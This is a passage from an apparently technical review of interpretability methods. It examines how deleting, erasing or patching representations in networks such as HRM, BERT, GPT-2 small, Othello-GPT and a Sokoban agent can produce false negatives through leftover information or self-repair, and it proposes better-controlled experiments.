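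Krishna and colleagues therefore treat the puzzle as the independent unit, and count steps, directions or noise seeds on the same puzzle as repeated measurements. Aamir and Bin Adil do the same with questions. To get their intervals, they repeatedly drew whole questions at random, each with all its objections, and recalculated the effect. Rodrigues and Kang also compare their deletions puzzle by puzzle, and the puzzle is the right unit for a claim about one trained network.

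A claim about a kind of network should be tested on several trained networks of that kind. Jiang trained four of each kind from different random seeds, and they often differed enormously. Deleting 32 probe directions from small Mamba networks trained on the odd-or-even task removed 37% of their above-chance accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. Testing thousands more sequences on one of these networks would have measured its own effect more precisely but would still have been a poor way to estimate the effect in the others.

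Some apparent variation between seeds comes from the analysis. In Jiang's Mamba networks for bracket depth, probes were perfect at several consecutive layers, so the "best" layer was the third in some networks and the fourth in others. Deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by 12% to 14% at one of these layers and did not reduce it at the other. Jiang now uses the earliest layer whose probe is within half a point of the best.

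The evidence about HRM's probe directions comes from one trained network for each kind of puzzle. The comparison of the two training methods is limited in the same way, because Rodrigues and Kang trained only one network with each method. On their 200 puzzles, deleting SAE features harmed one network far more than the other, and a few more training runs would show whether the training method is the reason.

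## When the deletion leaves the information in place

The deletion may have produced a null result in HRM because it left the violations readable from the rest of the activation. If HRM uses this remaining information, the result is a false negative. The refit test checks whether the information remains by training a new probe on the altered activations and seeing whether it recovers the violations.

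### A variable stored twice

Jiang illustrates the problem with an activation of just two numbers. Let y be 1 when some fact is true and −1 when it is false, and suppose the network stores it twice:

h = (y, y)

If the probe happens to use only the first number, its direction is (1, 0), and deleting that direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe now gives the same answer for every input, but a new probe can read y from the second number without error. The effect on the network's answers depends on what the later layers read:

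| Later layers read | Before | After | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first number | 1 or −1 | 0 | the network can no longer tell the cases apart |
| the second number | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 | none |
| the sum of both | 2 or −2 | 1 or −1 | none, but with half the margin |

The variable stays readable in all three cases, so a large drop in accuracy is no easier to interpret than a small one. It shows that the network depends on the first number, but not what the network would do without y. (The third case is an addition to Jiang's example.)

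Deleting a probe's direction usually removes both of two exact copies, because most probes penalise large weights and so give the copies equal weight. Copies of unequal quality are harder to remove. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects the first number and noise with a standard deviation of 2 affects the second. The best linear probe gives the first number four times the weight and is right 87% of the time. After researchers delete its direction, a new probe is still right about 65% of the time. An activation with hundreds of numbers may contain enough weaker copies for a new probe to regain the full accuracy.

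### Refitting the probe

Jiang ran the refit test on small networks trained on three tasks: the bracket-depth and parity (odd-or-even) tasks discussed earlier, and a permutation task. In the permutation task, each token either swaps the first two of three objects or rotates all three, and the network has to name which of the six possible orders results. Five kinds of four-layer network (a transformer, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent networks) were each trained on each task from four random seeds, for a total of 60 networks.

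The new probes lost almost no accuracy. In the bracket transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion, and in the parity Mamba's last layer it went from 0.987 to 0.988. After one direction was deleted, 58 of the 60 networks were within 0.02 of their original probe accuracy. The other two were both parity Mambas, and only one of them lost much accuracy.

A probe for bracket depth distinguishes eleven values, so it reads ten independent directions. Jiang also deleted all ten at once, but a new probe still recovered the depth.

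A refit is valid only if the new probe reads exactly the activation that the deletion changed. This is easy to get wrong in a Mamba block, which returns its own output and the running residual stream as two separate tensors, because the activation after the block is their sum. Jiang found that the stored residual alone differs from the true activation by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

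### Deleting until no probe works

If deleting one direction doesn't remove the information, researchers can delete more. Jiang's deletions of up to 100 directions, described earlier, used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. This method trains a probe, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common answer.

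The deleted directions span a subspace, and researchers then remove all of it while the network runs. If the loop has finished, linear probes of the kind used can no longer recover the variable. But the method doesn't limit the size of the subspace.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to test whether a model uses a property. They deleted one linguistic property at a time from the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text around them, and passed the result to its output layer. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. In this version of the test, the input included the words to be predicted, so BERT named about 94% of them correctly without any deletion.

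| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions deleted | Words correct after erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
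| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

HRM's probes would need a null result like the one for phrases. A probe read phrase boundaries far better than the base rate. After the erasure, new probes only matched that rate, but BERT predicted words as well as before. Its output layer therefore doesn't need linearly readable phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers, and accuracy did fall somewhat when they hid the words and erased phrase boundaries from the middle layers.

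In the row for coarse parts of speech, the accuracy losses are also what we would expect from removing that information. With the words hidden, erasing parts of speech reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Part of speech helps more in predicting determiners because there are only a few of them, compared with thousands of nouns.

### A null result that reversed

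Jiang applied the same erasure to the networks in which deleting one direction had seemed harmless. The clearest contrast comes from two pretrained language models fine-tuned on parity. The table gives the accuracy they lost, as a share of their accuracy above chance:

| Model | One probe direction | Up to 256 probe directions | Equally many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 3.6% | 71% | 2.4% |
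| Mamba, 130 million parameters | 0.02% | 89% | 1.3% |

In the small parity and permutation networks, deleting one direction cost at most 4.9%. Erasing the subspace cost between 78% and 98% for nine of the ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 4% for random subspaces. (The contrast in the small networks may be less sharp, because an appendix to the paper gives losses of 19% and 32% from a single direction for two of the parity networks and doesn't explain the difference.)

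We know that these networks use parity because it is the answer they have to give, so the experiment is a good check on the method. Deleting a single direction had almost no effect even though the output layer must use parity, so the null results there were false negatives. Mamba's results for bracket depth are another example. In the last of its 24 layers, a probe decoded the depth with 99% accuracy, but deleting the probe's direction lowered performance by only 0.7%. The same kind of deletion in the twentieth layer lowered it by 46%. Choosing the layer with the best probe can therefore hide a large effect a few layers earlier.

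For the same reason, the large losses are weak evidence about how the networks compute parity. Most of them come from deletions in the last layer or the last few, where, as in Singh's bracket experiment, a deletion mainly tests what information the output layer uses. Jiang concludes that the representations are "load-bearing", which is correct, but the networks may need them only for the final readout.

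The erasures were also often incomplete. Probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained networks before the limit of 256 deleted directions. On parity, where chance is 50%, new probes still scored 54% in Pythia and 64% in Mamba. Jiang therefore treats the measured losses as lower bounds on the loss a complete erasure would cause. After Jiang deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions in the small LSTMs, a new probe still read parity with 86% accuracy, but the networks had lost 96% of their accuracy above chance. By the refit test's logic, that loss doesn't show how the networks would perform without parity information.

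In one small Mamba network, by contrast, deleting 23 directions brought a new probe down to 51.4%, but the network kept solving the task as well as before. Jiang doesn't explain this result. The deletion was in the last layer, so apparently only a normalisation step and the output layer came after it. Normalisation rescales the activation by its length, which could have made parity readable again if the length still carried some information.

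### Erasing a yes-or-no variable with one dimension

Iterative projection deletes so many directions partly because the probe's direction is the wrong one to delete. *LEACE* (2023) explains why and gives a formula for a better one. It proves that a linear predictor can't improve on a constant guess exactly when the activations have the same average for every value of the variable. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation. If the "yes" and "no" groups share an average, the predictor gives both the same average output. Variation around that output can't reduce the expected error under any convex error measure, including the one used in logistic regression.

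Let δ be the average activation of the "yes" cases minus that of the "no" cases. After the deletion of a probe direction w, the difference is

δ′ = δ − (δ·w)w

Deleting the probe direction w removes the whole difference δ only if w points along δ. But a probe gives less weight to noisy entries, so its direction usually differs from δ. In the example with two unequal copies, δ is (2, 2) and the probe direction is about (0.97, 0.24). Deleting that direction leaves a difference of (−0.35, 1.41), about half the original length.

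The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no variable, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − [a·(x − μ) / (a·δ)] δ, with a = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary together. The vector a is the direction a least-squares probe would use. The method measures the variable along this direction but subtracts it along the difference in averages. It removes one dimension, as the deletion in HRM does, and needs no training loop.

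| Method | What it removes for a yes-or-no variable | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of the probe direction | one dimension | that probe gives the same answer everywhere |
| Iterative nullspace projection | often dozens of dimensions | new linear probes do no better than the most common answer, if the loop finishes |
| Least-squares erasure | one dimension | no linear predictor has a lower expected error than a constant guess, on the data used to fit it |

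The choice of erasure method can change a study's conclusion. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, erasing from one layer at a time, 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, and probes could still predict part of speech better than the base rate. Least-squares erasure removed only 17 dimensions. Iterative projection did the most damage at layer 6, and least-squares erasure did the most at layer 11. A researcher who had used only iterative projection would have concluded that BERT uses parts of speech in the middle of the network, but the peak at layer 6 was probably an effect of losing hundreds of dimensions.

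### What else an erasure can remove

Researchers usually compare deleting a large subspace with deleting a random one of the same size, but this control becomes less informative as the subspace grows. In one version of their BERT experiment, Elazar and colleagues needed 820 directions to erase grammatical relations, more than BERT's 768 dimensions. BERT predicted 4.67% of words correctly after either the erasure or the control, so the comparison was useless. In Pythia's bracket task, removing 256 random directions reduced performance by 42%, compared with 92% for the probe directions.

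A random subspace may also contain less of the activation's variance than the probe's subspace does. Jiang matched the variance of the controls for single directions, but not for subspaces. This hardly matters in the small parity networks, where a random subspace of 96 out of 128 dimensions contains three quarters of the variance on average. In the pretrained models, a random subspace of 256 out of 768 dimensions contains only a third on average, so the probe's subspace could have contained up to three times as much.

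Correlated features are a harder problem, since deleting random directions doesn't control for them at all. As *LEACE* recounts, Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed in 2022, with both theory and experiments, that iterative projection needlessly damages useful parts of an activation that are unrelated to the variable. Least-squares erasure reduces this damage. The paper demonstrates this by erasing parts of speech at every layer of several language models and measuring their prediction error in bits per byte:

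| Model | No deletion | Random deletion | Least-squares erasure | An older formula, SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Both methods make parts of speech linearly unreadable, so the older formula's extra damage must come from something else it removes or distorts. A study that used only that formula would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech. Even with the least-squares method, Pythia's error is suspiciously high. A predictor that uses only token frequencies has an error of 2.66, and a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better.

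No method can avoid all such losses. If another feature correlates with the variable and stays fully readable, a probe can still use it to predict the variable, so the erasure is incomplete. In HRM, rule violations correlate with the quality of the draft. Suppose half of all cells are in failing drafts, where 22% of cells clash with another cell, and none of the cells in other drafts do. Then 11% of all cells clash. A probe that detected only whether the draft was failing could change its estimate from 11% to either 22% or 0%. Completely erasing information about violations therefore also requires removing some information about the draft's quality, and any damage could come from that.

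Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by restoring the erased property. They attached the correct label to each altered activation, trained a new output layer, and measured whether accuracy recovered. For coarse parts of speech, it rose to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, so that erasure had also removed other information. But a correct label also gives the model information about the word, which makes full recovery weaker evidence that nothing else was removed. Attaching labels to unaltered activations and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

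For HRM, comparing cells within the same draft would be better. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each stratum, or subgroup. If each draft is a stratum, researchers can compute δ from the difference between clashing and other cells in each draft, averaged over drafts. Subtracting along this δ would leave most information about the draft's quality in place. The refitted probe would then have to distinguish clashing cells from others in the same draft.

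An erasure fitted to all cells together could also miss violation information that depends on the cell's digit. Violations could shift the activation one way in cells that hold a 3 and the other way in cells that hold a 7, and these shifts might cancel in the overall average. HRM's activations identify each cell's digit almost perfectly, so later layers could combine the digit with the shift to recover the violation. A careful refit would therefore include a separate probe for each digit.

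### Information that linear probes can't read

Suppose a component is 0 in clashing cells, and −1 or 1 with equal probability in all others. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression gives the component no weight, and least-squares erasure would leave it unchanged. Yet the component's absolute value separates the groups perfectly, and a network with one hidden layer can easily compute it. Even a linear score does better than chance with a hand-picked threshold. Labeling every value below 0.5 a clash correctly classifies all the clashing cells and half of the others.

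Jiang replies that the claim concerns linear readability, because that is what a linear probe measures. Small neural networks trained as probes on the unaltered activations scored at most 0.75 points higher than linear probes at the layers that mattered most. This makes it less likely that much nonlinear information remains after the erasure, but doesn't rule it out, because a second, nonlinear copy would not raise the score of a probe that is already nearly perfect. The nonlinear probes should also be refitted after the erasure.

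Nonlinear probes gained almost nothing over linear ones on HRM's Sudoku activations. In mazes, Rodrigues and Kang found gains of up to 17.4 points, mainly on whether the low-level state shows start and goal as connected, so a linear erasure there would probably leave much of the information behind.

Researchers have tried to erase nonlinear information too. According to Jiang, a 2022 method by Ravfogel and colleagues blocked one type of nonlinear classifier, but another type could still read the variable. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose. Anyone reporting a refit test therefore has to name the kinds of probe it covers.

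### The experiment that would decide the question for HRM

Rodrigues and Kang cite iterative projection and amnesic probing as precedents, but they don't report refitting a probe after the deletion. The only hint of how much information their deletion left behind is the earlier estimate that deleting one run's violation direction leaves about 70% of the length of another run's violation direction.

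Part of that remainder is the second probe's own error. If each run finds a common direction plus independent error, deleting one run's direction leaves the common direction with 54% of its length. Deleting all five runs' directions would still leave 27%. We can't tell from these lengths how accurate a new probe would be, because accuracy also depends on the noise along the remainder. Until someone refits the probe, the null result is not evidence that HRM ignores the violations.

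As a minimum test, which would take little work, researchers would repeat the original deletion, save the altered states, and train new violation probes on the states from some puzzles. They would then compare these probes' balanced accuracy on other puzzles with that of probes trained on the unaltered states. If the accuracies match, the deletion left the information in place, and the published null result is not evidence about whether HRM uses the violations.

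To test whether HRM uses information about violations, researchers would need to erase it completely. HRM updates its two states 96 times in all, and each update could reintroduce the information. Researchers would fit a within-draft eraser after the first update, apply it, run the network to the next update, fit another eraser to the resulting states, and so on. *LEACE* uses this order for the layers of a language model, because erasers fitted to the unaltered network may no longer work once earlier erasures have changed its activations. After each erasure, researchers would train linear and nonlinear probes on the erased states to test whether the violations were still readable.

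The test would again compare the revision rate of clashing digits with that of other digits. The control would move every activation equally far in a random direction at the same 96 points.

| New probes after the erasure | Revision of clashing digits, compared with the control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| still read the violations | no difference | none about use |
| still read the violations | falls further | HRM relies on the deleted directions, but perhaps not for the violations |
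| fail | no difference | HRM doesn't need a stored record of violations in each cell |
| fail | falls further | HRM uses that record, or something the erasure removed with it |

The third conclusion is narrower than "HRM ignores violations", because the erasure leaves the digits in all 81 cells, and HRM's attention layers can compare them again during any update. A violation is a relation between cells, and the erasure removes its trace from each cell separately. Erasing the digits as well would prevent the comparison, but it would also destroy the draft that HRM is supposed to improve.

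## When the network makes up for what was deleted

Even if an erasure leaves nothing for a new probe to detect, it can produce a false negative, because it acts at only one place in the network. Later parts may recompute the erased fact from other information, or reach the same answer without it. Researchers call this self-repair. In a transformer it can happen in any layer after the deletion, and in HRM it can also happen in any later step.

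### Backup heads

An early case came from GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how it completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, play a large part in writing the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues deleted all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight other heads, already known as backups, roughly tripled their direct contribution to that lead, from 0.57 to 1.68.

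To measure how much damage the backups had offset, Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers again and held the eight backups at the outputs they have in the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. Without the backups' response, the deletion would therefore have reduced the lead by about 0.85 logits, whereas the ordinary ablation reduced it by only a third of that.

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger language model in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair systematically in 2024 and concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Some of it comes from parts that normally suppress the answer. One head in GPT-2 small, for instance, lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict, so it suppresses less once the name movers are deleted.

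Another part of self-repair comes from normalisation, in which a transformer divides an activation by its length before using it. For example, the activation (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If researchers delete the first number, the length drops to 4 and the result is (0, 1). The second number is now 25% larger after normalisation, although its original value is still 4. When Gong and colleagues kept the divisors at their original values, the backups still showed about 80% of their increase in importance, so normalisation explains only a small part of this case. HRM also normalises after every part of every layer, but deleting one direction hardly changes an activation's length unless that direction accounts for much of it.

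### Ranking the parts again after a deletion

A backup is hard to find in the intact network because deleting it alone does little. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's importance twice, once in the intact model and once after deleting a primary set S, here the three name movers. The score for a head u is the difference:

score(u) = D(u after S is gone) − D(u in the intact model)

D measures how much deleting u changes the logits. It is the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each word. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

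They tested how well such rankings pick out the eight known backups from 141 candidates. A random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking by | AUC |
|---|---|
| damage from deleting the head alone | 0.60 |
| the best of four standard scores from the intact model, including that one | 0.67 |
| the best score taken only after the name movers are gone | 0.77 |
| growth in importance between the two conditions | 0.94 |

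The result depends on which heads are deleted first. Deleting other sets of three heads at similar depth, which caused similar damage, gave an AUC of only about 0.40.

The table understates how useful intact-model measurements can be. A score based on which heads are active together reached 0.93, although the heads it chose matched the known backups less well in a later deletion test. Growth in importance is also a much less accurate predictor of repair outside this one circuit. It correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve other tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

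### A fixed opposing influence

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of these parts don't switch on. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the right answer's lead, and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever the first one adds. Together they add 1.5. If researchers delete the first neuron, the later one subtracts nothing, so the lead falls by 1.5 rather than 3. The later neuron seems to have made up the difference, even though its rule hasn't changed.

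A single deletion can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal by degrees. They gave four language models pairs of statements that differ in one asserted fact, so that one is true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carry about half of the verdict. They set such a neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. At a dose of λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

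At each dose they measured the contribution E of a later part r, which is how far the right verdict's lead falls when r takes the value it would have on the other statement. They found an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

For one late neuron in the model Mistral, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398:

| Dose λ | Contribution to the right verdict |
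|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.79 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.39 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | about 0 |

This neuron works against the right verdict both in the intact model and after the signal is removed. Removing the signal raises its contribution by 0.40, so someone looking only at that change might well mistake it for a backup.

Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, as in the example. It was positive for the other 16, which pass the signal on and so add to the damage. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted most of the variation at ±½. This supports a gradual response, but the response may not be linear, because a quadratic curve predicted the same points with about a sixth of the error. The response also levels off beyond −1. The evidence comes only from one true-or-false task, with parts chosen because their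 output weights favour or suppress words about truth, and from the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small.

In that circuit, seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. The head that suppresses the predicted word had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The slopes of the five backup heads among the seven sum to only −0.31, so reduced suppression probably contributed more to the apparent repair than the backup heads did.

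The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but those heads already contributed 0.57 logits before any deletion, and their response grew with each name mover removed. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a part that is inactive until a deletion. The distinction matters because researchers can measure opposition already present in the intact network and allow for it, whereas a part that switches on in response to a deletion shows up only afterward. The distinction doesn't matter for interpreting a null result, because either mechanism can hide the importance of what was deleted.

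### Recomputation in HRM

HRM needs neither backups nor opposing parts to recover, because it receives the puzzle again at every low-level update and can work out the rule violations again from its draft. Rodrigues and Kang measured how well it recovers by setting the high-level state z_H to zero at a single step, with the steps numbered from 0 to 15. These are the results on 1,000 Sudokus:

| What they did to z_H | Change in points | Correct cells |
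|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 81.8% |
| froze it after the first step | −9.1 | 72.7% |
| zeroed it at step 0 | −6.8 | 75.0% |
| zeroed it at step 12 | −13.0 | 68.8% |
| zeroed it at step 15, the last | −26.0 | 55.8% |
| zeroed it at every step | −19.3 | 62.5% |

Deleting information from z_H does more harm at later steps, which Rodrigues and Kang take as evidence that z_H holds a solution that HRM gradually refines. The freezing results support this, because stopping all changes to z_H does less harm the later it happens, and almost none by step 8. The deletion results alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because HRM has fifteen more steps to recover after a deletion at step 0, but only the rest of the current step after one at step 15. Later deletions would therefore do more harm even if z_H held equally useful information throughout.

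Oddly, zeroing z_H at every step, including the last, does less damage than zeroing it at the last step alone. This would be hard to explain if the deletion only removed information. The low-level state z_L may be the reason. When z_H is zeroed only at the last step, z_L has developed over fifteen normal steps alongside a draft that suddenly disappears. When z_H is zeroed at every step, z_L develops alongside the blank state and may work better with it, even though training produces neither combination.

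The first draft gives another reason to suspect the zeros themselves. Starting from its usual initial state, HRM gets about 73% of cells right after one step. If zeroing z_H at the last step merely wiped out earlier work, HRM should be able to start over and do about as well. Instead it gets 55.8%, and 62.5% when z_H is zeroed throughout. So 10 to 17 points of the damage seem to come from putting HRM into an unfamiliar state. (Part of the gap could have another cause if Rodrigues and Kang zeroed z_H halfway through a step, because HRM would then have had less computation left.)

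HRM behaves unreliably in unfamiliar conditions. Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that it keeps its answer once it has solved one of the hard Sudokus it was built for. On puzzles with only a row or a single cell left to fill, which were absent from its training, it often reaches the correct answer and then changes it, remaining stable on only about 75% of them.

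Ren and Liu's work also helps explain the 6.8 points lost at step 0. HRM begins every puzzle from the same fixed state, so if the zeroing came at the start, it removed no information about the puzzle. Yet HRM did not make up the loss in the fifteen steps that followed. Ren and Liu show that HRM can get stuck in a stable state with a wrong answer. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* reports much the same for the Tiny Recursive Model, where the starting state decides which stable state a run ends in. An early deletion may therefore send some runs into a wrong stable state that they never leave.

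A disturbance can also lead to a better final state. Ren and Liu raised HRM's accuracy on these Sudokus from 55.0% to 96.9%, partly by varying the input to get several attempts at each puzzle. A deletion might likewise lead HRM to solve some of the many puzzles it normally fails and to fail others it normally solves. Average accuracy would combine these opposite changes, so researchers should report how many puzzles change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

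The earlier results for z_L look like recomputation, because HRM loses little when z_L is zeroed at one step but 19.3 points when it is zeroed at every step. Freezing z_L at an old value complicates this interpretation because it has a negligible effect, so HRM evidently doesn't need up-to-date values from the previous step. Either the old values contain something about the puzzle that HRM can't rebuild quickly, or repeated zeroing does harm of its own.

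For single constraint variables, these results show only that recomputation is possible. No experiment has deleted the violations and then checked whether HRM restored them.

### A blank state and a wrong one

Mazes are a clear example of replacement revealing an effect that deletion misses. Rodrigues and Kang either zeroed a state at one step or replaced it with the state from another maze at the same step. Without intervention, 92% to 93.5% of paths are valid, and the table gives the change in that share.

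| New content of the state | z_L | z_H before the last step | z_H at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | −4.5 at most | −2.5 at step 12 | −38.5 |
| the state from another maze | −43 to −56 | −0.8 at step 4 | −26 |

Replacing z_L shows that its content has a large influence on the answer in mazes. The zeroing test alone would have suggested that it hardly matters. The 43 to 56 point figures hold from step 4 onward, and the paper's appendix extends them to every step tested.

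A likely explanation is that zeros leave a gap, which the next updates can fill from z_H and the maze itself. Another maze's z_L contains a complete set of wrong information, with nothing to mark it as wrong. HRM combines it with the real maze and often doesn't recover, even with eleven steps to go. By contrast, HRM can rebuild the high-level state, z_H, after either intervention, presumably from z_L, unless the intervention comes after the last step, when no steps remain. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that in mazes, z_L carries the path between steps and z_H delivers it at the end.

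The experiment doesn't establish that replacing the path information causes the damage, because the other maze's z_L also carries its walls, start and goal, and probes can read walls from z_L perfectly. We also can't tell from the loss of a valid path what HRM drew instead. If it drew the other maze's route, the replacement transferred a path, but it may just have drawn a broken path. Using donor mazes with the same walls but a different start and goal would narrow down the explanations.

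### Better deletions, and what they cost

Deleting the variable wherever it could reappear should prevent recomputation. In HRM that means deleting it after every update, as in the erasure test described earlier. In the Sudoku transformer it means deleting it at every position in the sequence, because the model can attend to the clues directly whenever it outputs a placement, without using the end-of-clues marker. But this much deletion moves the network further from the states that occurred in training, as HRM's 62.5% suggests. Erasing "7 stands in column 4" at the clue's position may also destroy the clue. And more deletion doesn't always do more damage, as the last step of HRM shows.

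If two parts can stand in for each other, researchers can delete both. Removing the name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, a clear sign of redundancy. It is hard to know which parts to combine, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and far more triples. If researchers already know the primary set, they can delete it and rank the heads again in only 284 runs, two per candidate plus two shared. In HRM, the natural pair to delete is the same variable in z_H and z_L, since each state can refill the other. Rodrigues and Kang report zeroing only one state at a time.

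Researchers can also measure the amount of repair. They first hold the later parts at their intact outputs during the deletion, which gives the direct effect, and then let those parts respond, which gives the total effect. In the two-neuron example, the direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 1.5, so repair accounts for the difference of 1.5. The method requires an extra run and mixes activations from two different computations, a combination that no input would produce. It also needs adjusting for HRM, whose output layer takes only the final z_H as input, so holding all later states fixed would give every early deletion a direct effect of zero. Researchers would have to hold only a small part fixed, such as the component along the violation direction.

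Varying the dose shows whether the response is gradual or starts suddenly. It also reveals what an ordinary deletion really does. A value v corresponds to the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron is at 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, so that m = 4 and Δ = −2. Setting it to zero gives λ = 8/(−2) = −4, which pushes the signal four times as far to the wrong side as the false statement would, rather than removing it. Replacing the neuron with its average is safer but still uneven. For the two name movers that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the average gave a λ outside the range from −1 to 1 in 8% of sentence pairs for one head and 40% for the other. Testing several doses multiplies the number of runs and requires matched inputs with opposite values. Such inputs are easy to make for true and false statements, but harder to make for a violation in HRM's own draft.

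Replacing a value with one from another input avoids the problems caused by setting it to zero. But the new value can still be inconsistent with the rest of the state, and the test shows whether the value is sufficient for a behavior, not whether it is necessary. Replacing a whole state changes every variable at once, so supporting a claim about one constraint requires changing only the variable that represents it.

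HRM starts every run from the same fixed state, which contains no information about the puzzle and is therefore an unusually clean replacement for a deleted state. If researchers reset both z_H and z_L to it before the last step, HRM would repeat its first step exactly and get about 73% of cells right. Resetting only z_H and comparing the result with that figure would show how much of the solution z_L had preserved, or how badly the two states fit together.

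## Writing a different value into the representation

Researchers who delete a variable can usually predict only that the network's answers will get worse, which almost any damage would also cause. Writing in a different value is a stricter test because the puzzle's rules determine which answers should change and to what, as the first section showed for the 7 in column 4.

To change a single variable, and not a whole state as Rodrigues and Kang did in HRM, researchers run the network on a base input and on a donor input where the variable has the other value, and copy over only the component along one direction v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula

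x′ = x + (v·x_donor − v·x)v

Resample ablation uses the same arithmetic but chooses the donor at random. When researchers write in a specific value, they know what that value is and can predict the solver's new answer. Many studies use no donor and instead add a multiple of the probe direction to the activation. They have to tune the multiple, and a large one can push the activation's component along that direction past any value that occurs on real inputs.

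### Flipping discs in Othello

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of earlier moves. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Changing the colour of one disc can therefore make some moves legal and others illegal, and a short program can list the moves affected.

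Their best probes were small neural networks, which gave no single direction to change, so they adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour, and repeated this after each later layer. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg simplified the method in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Since linear probes can classify each disc as "mine or theirs", reversing one direction in one layer was enough.

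In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new copy of the model and examined where such edits fail. Flipping two discs after layer 4 worked almost perfectly in one example. In another, Baldwin flipped the corner disc A1, which should not have changed the legal moves, but the model wrongly gave a low probability to a move at B4. The probe directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit had also flipped B2, and the low probability was correct for a board with both discs flipped. After any edit, researchers should therefore probe the other variables to check whether the edit changed them as well.

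An accurate probe doesn't guarantee a successful edit. Baldwin trained another model on games in which each player preferred moves near one corner of the board. Probes identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy, but no edit fully reversed the preference. Probes on the original model, which wasn't trained on such games, reached 93%, so most of the first probes' accuracy could have come from the positions of the discs.

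In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the probing to seven language models and found that all of them learn the board layout. This shows that the readable representation occurs in more models, but it adds no evidence that the models use it.

### Rerouting a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around walls onto targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays the game on an 8×8 grid, with 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and, if so, from which direction it would next do so. Other probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square.

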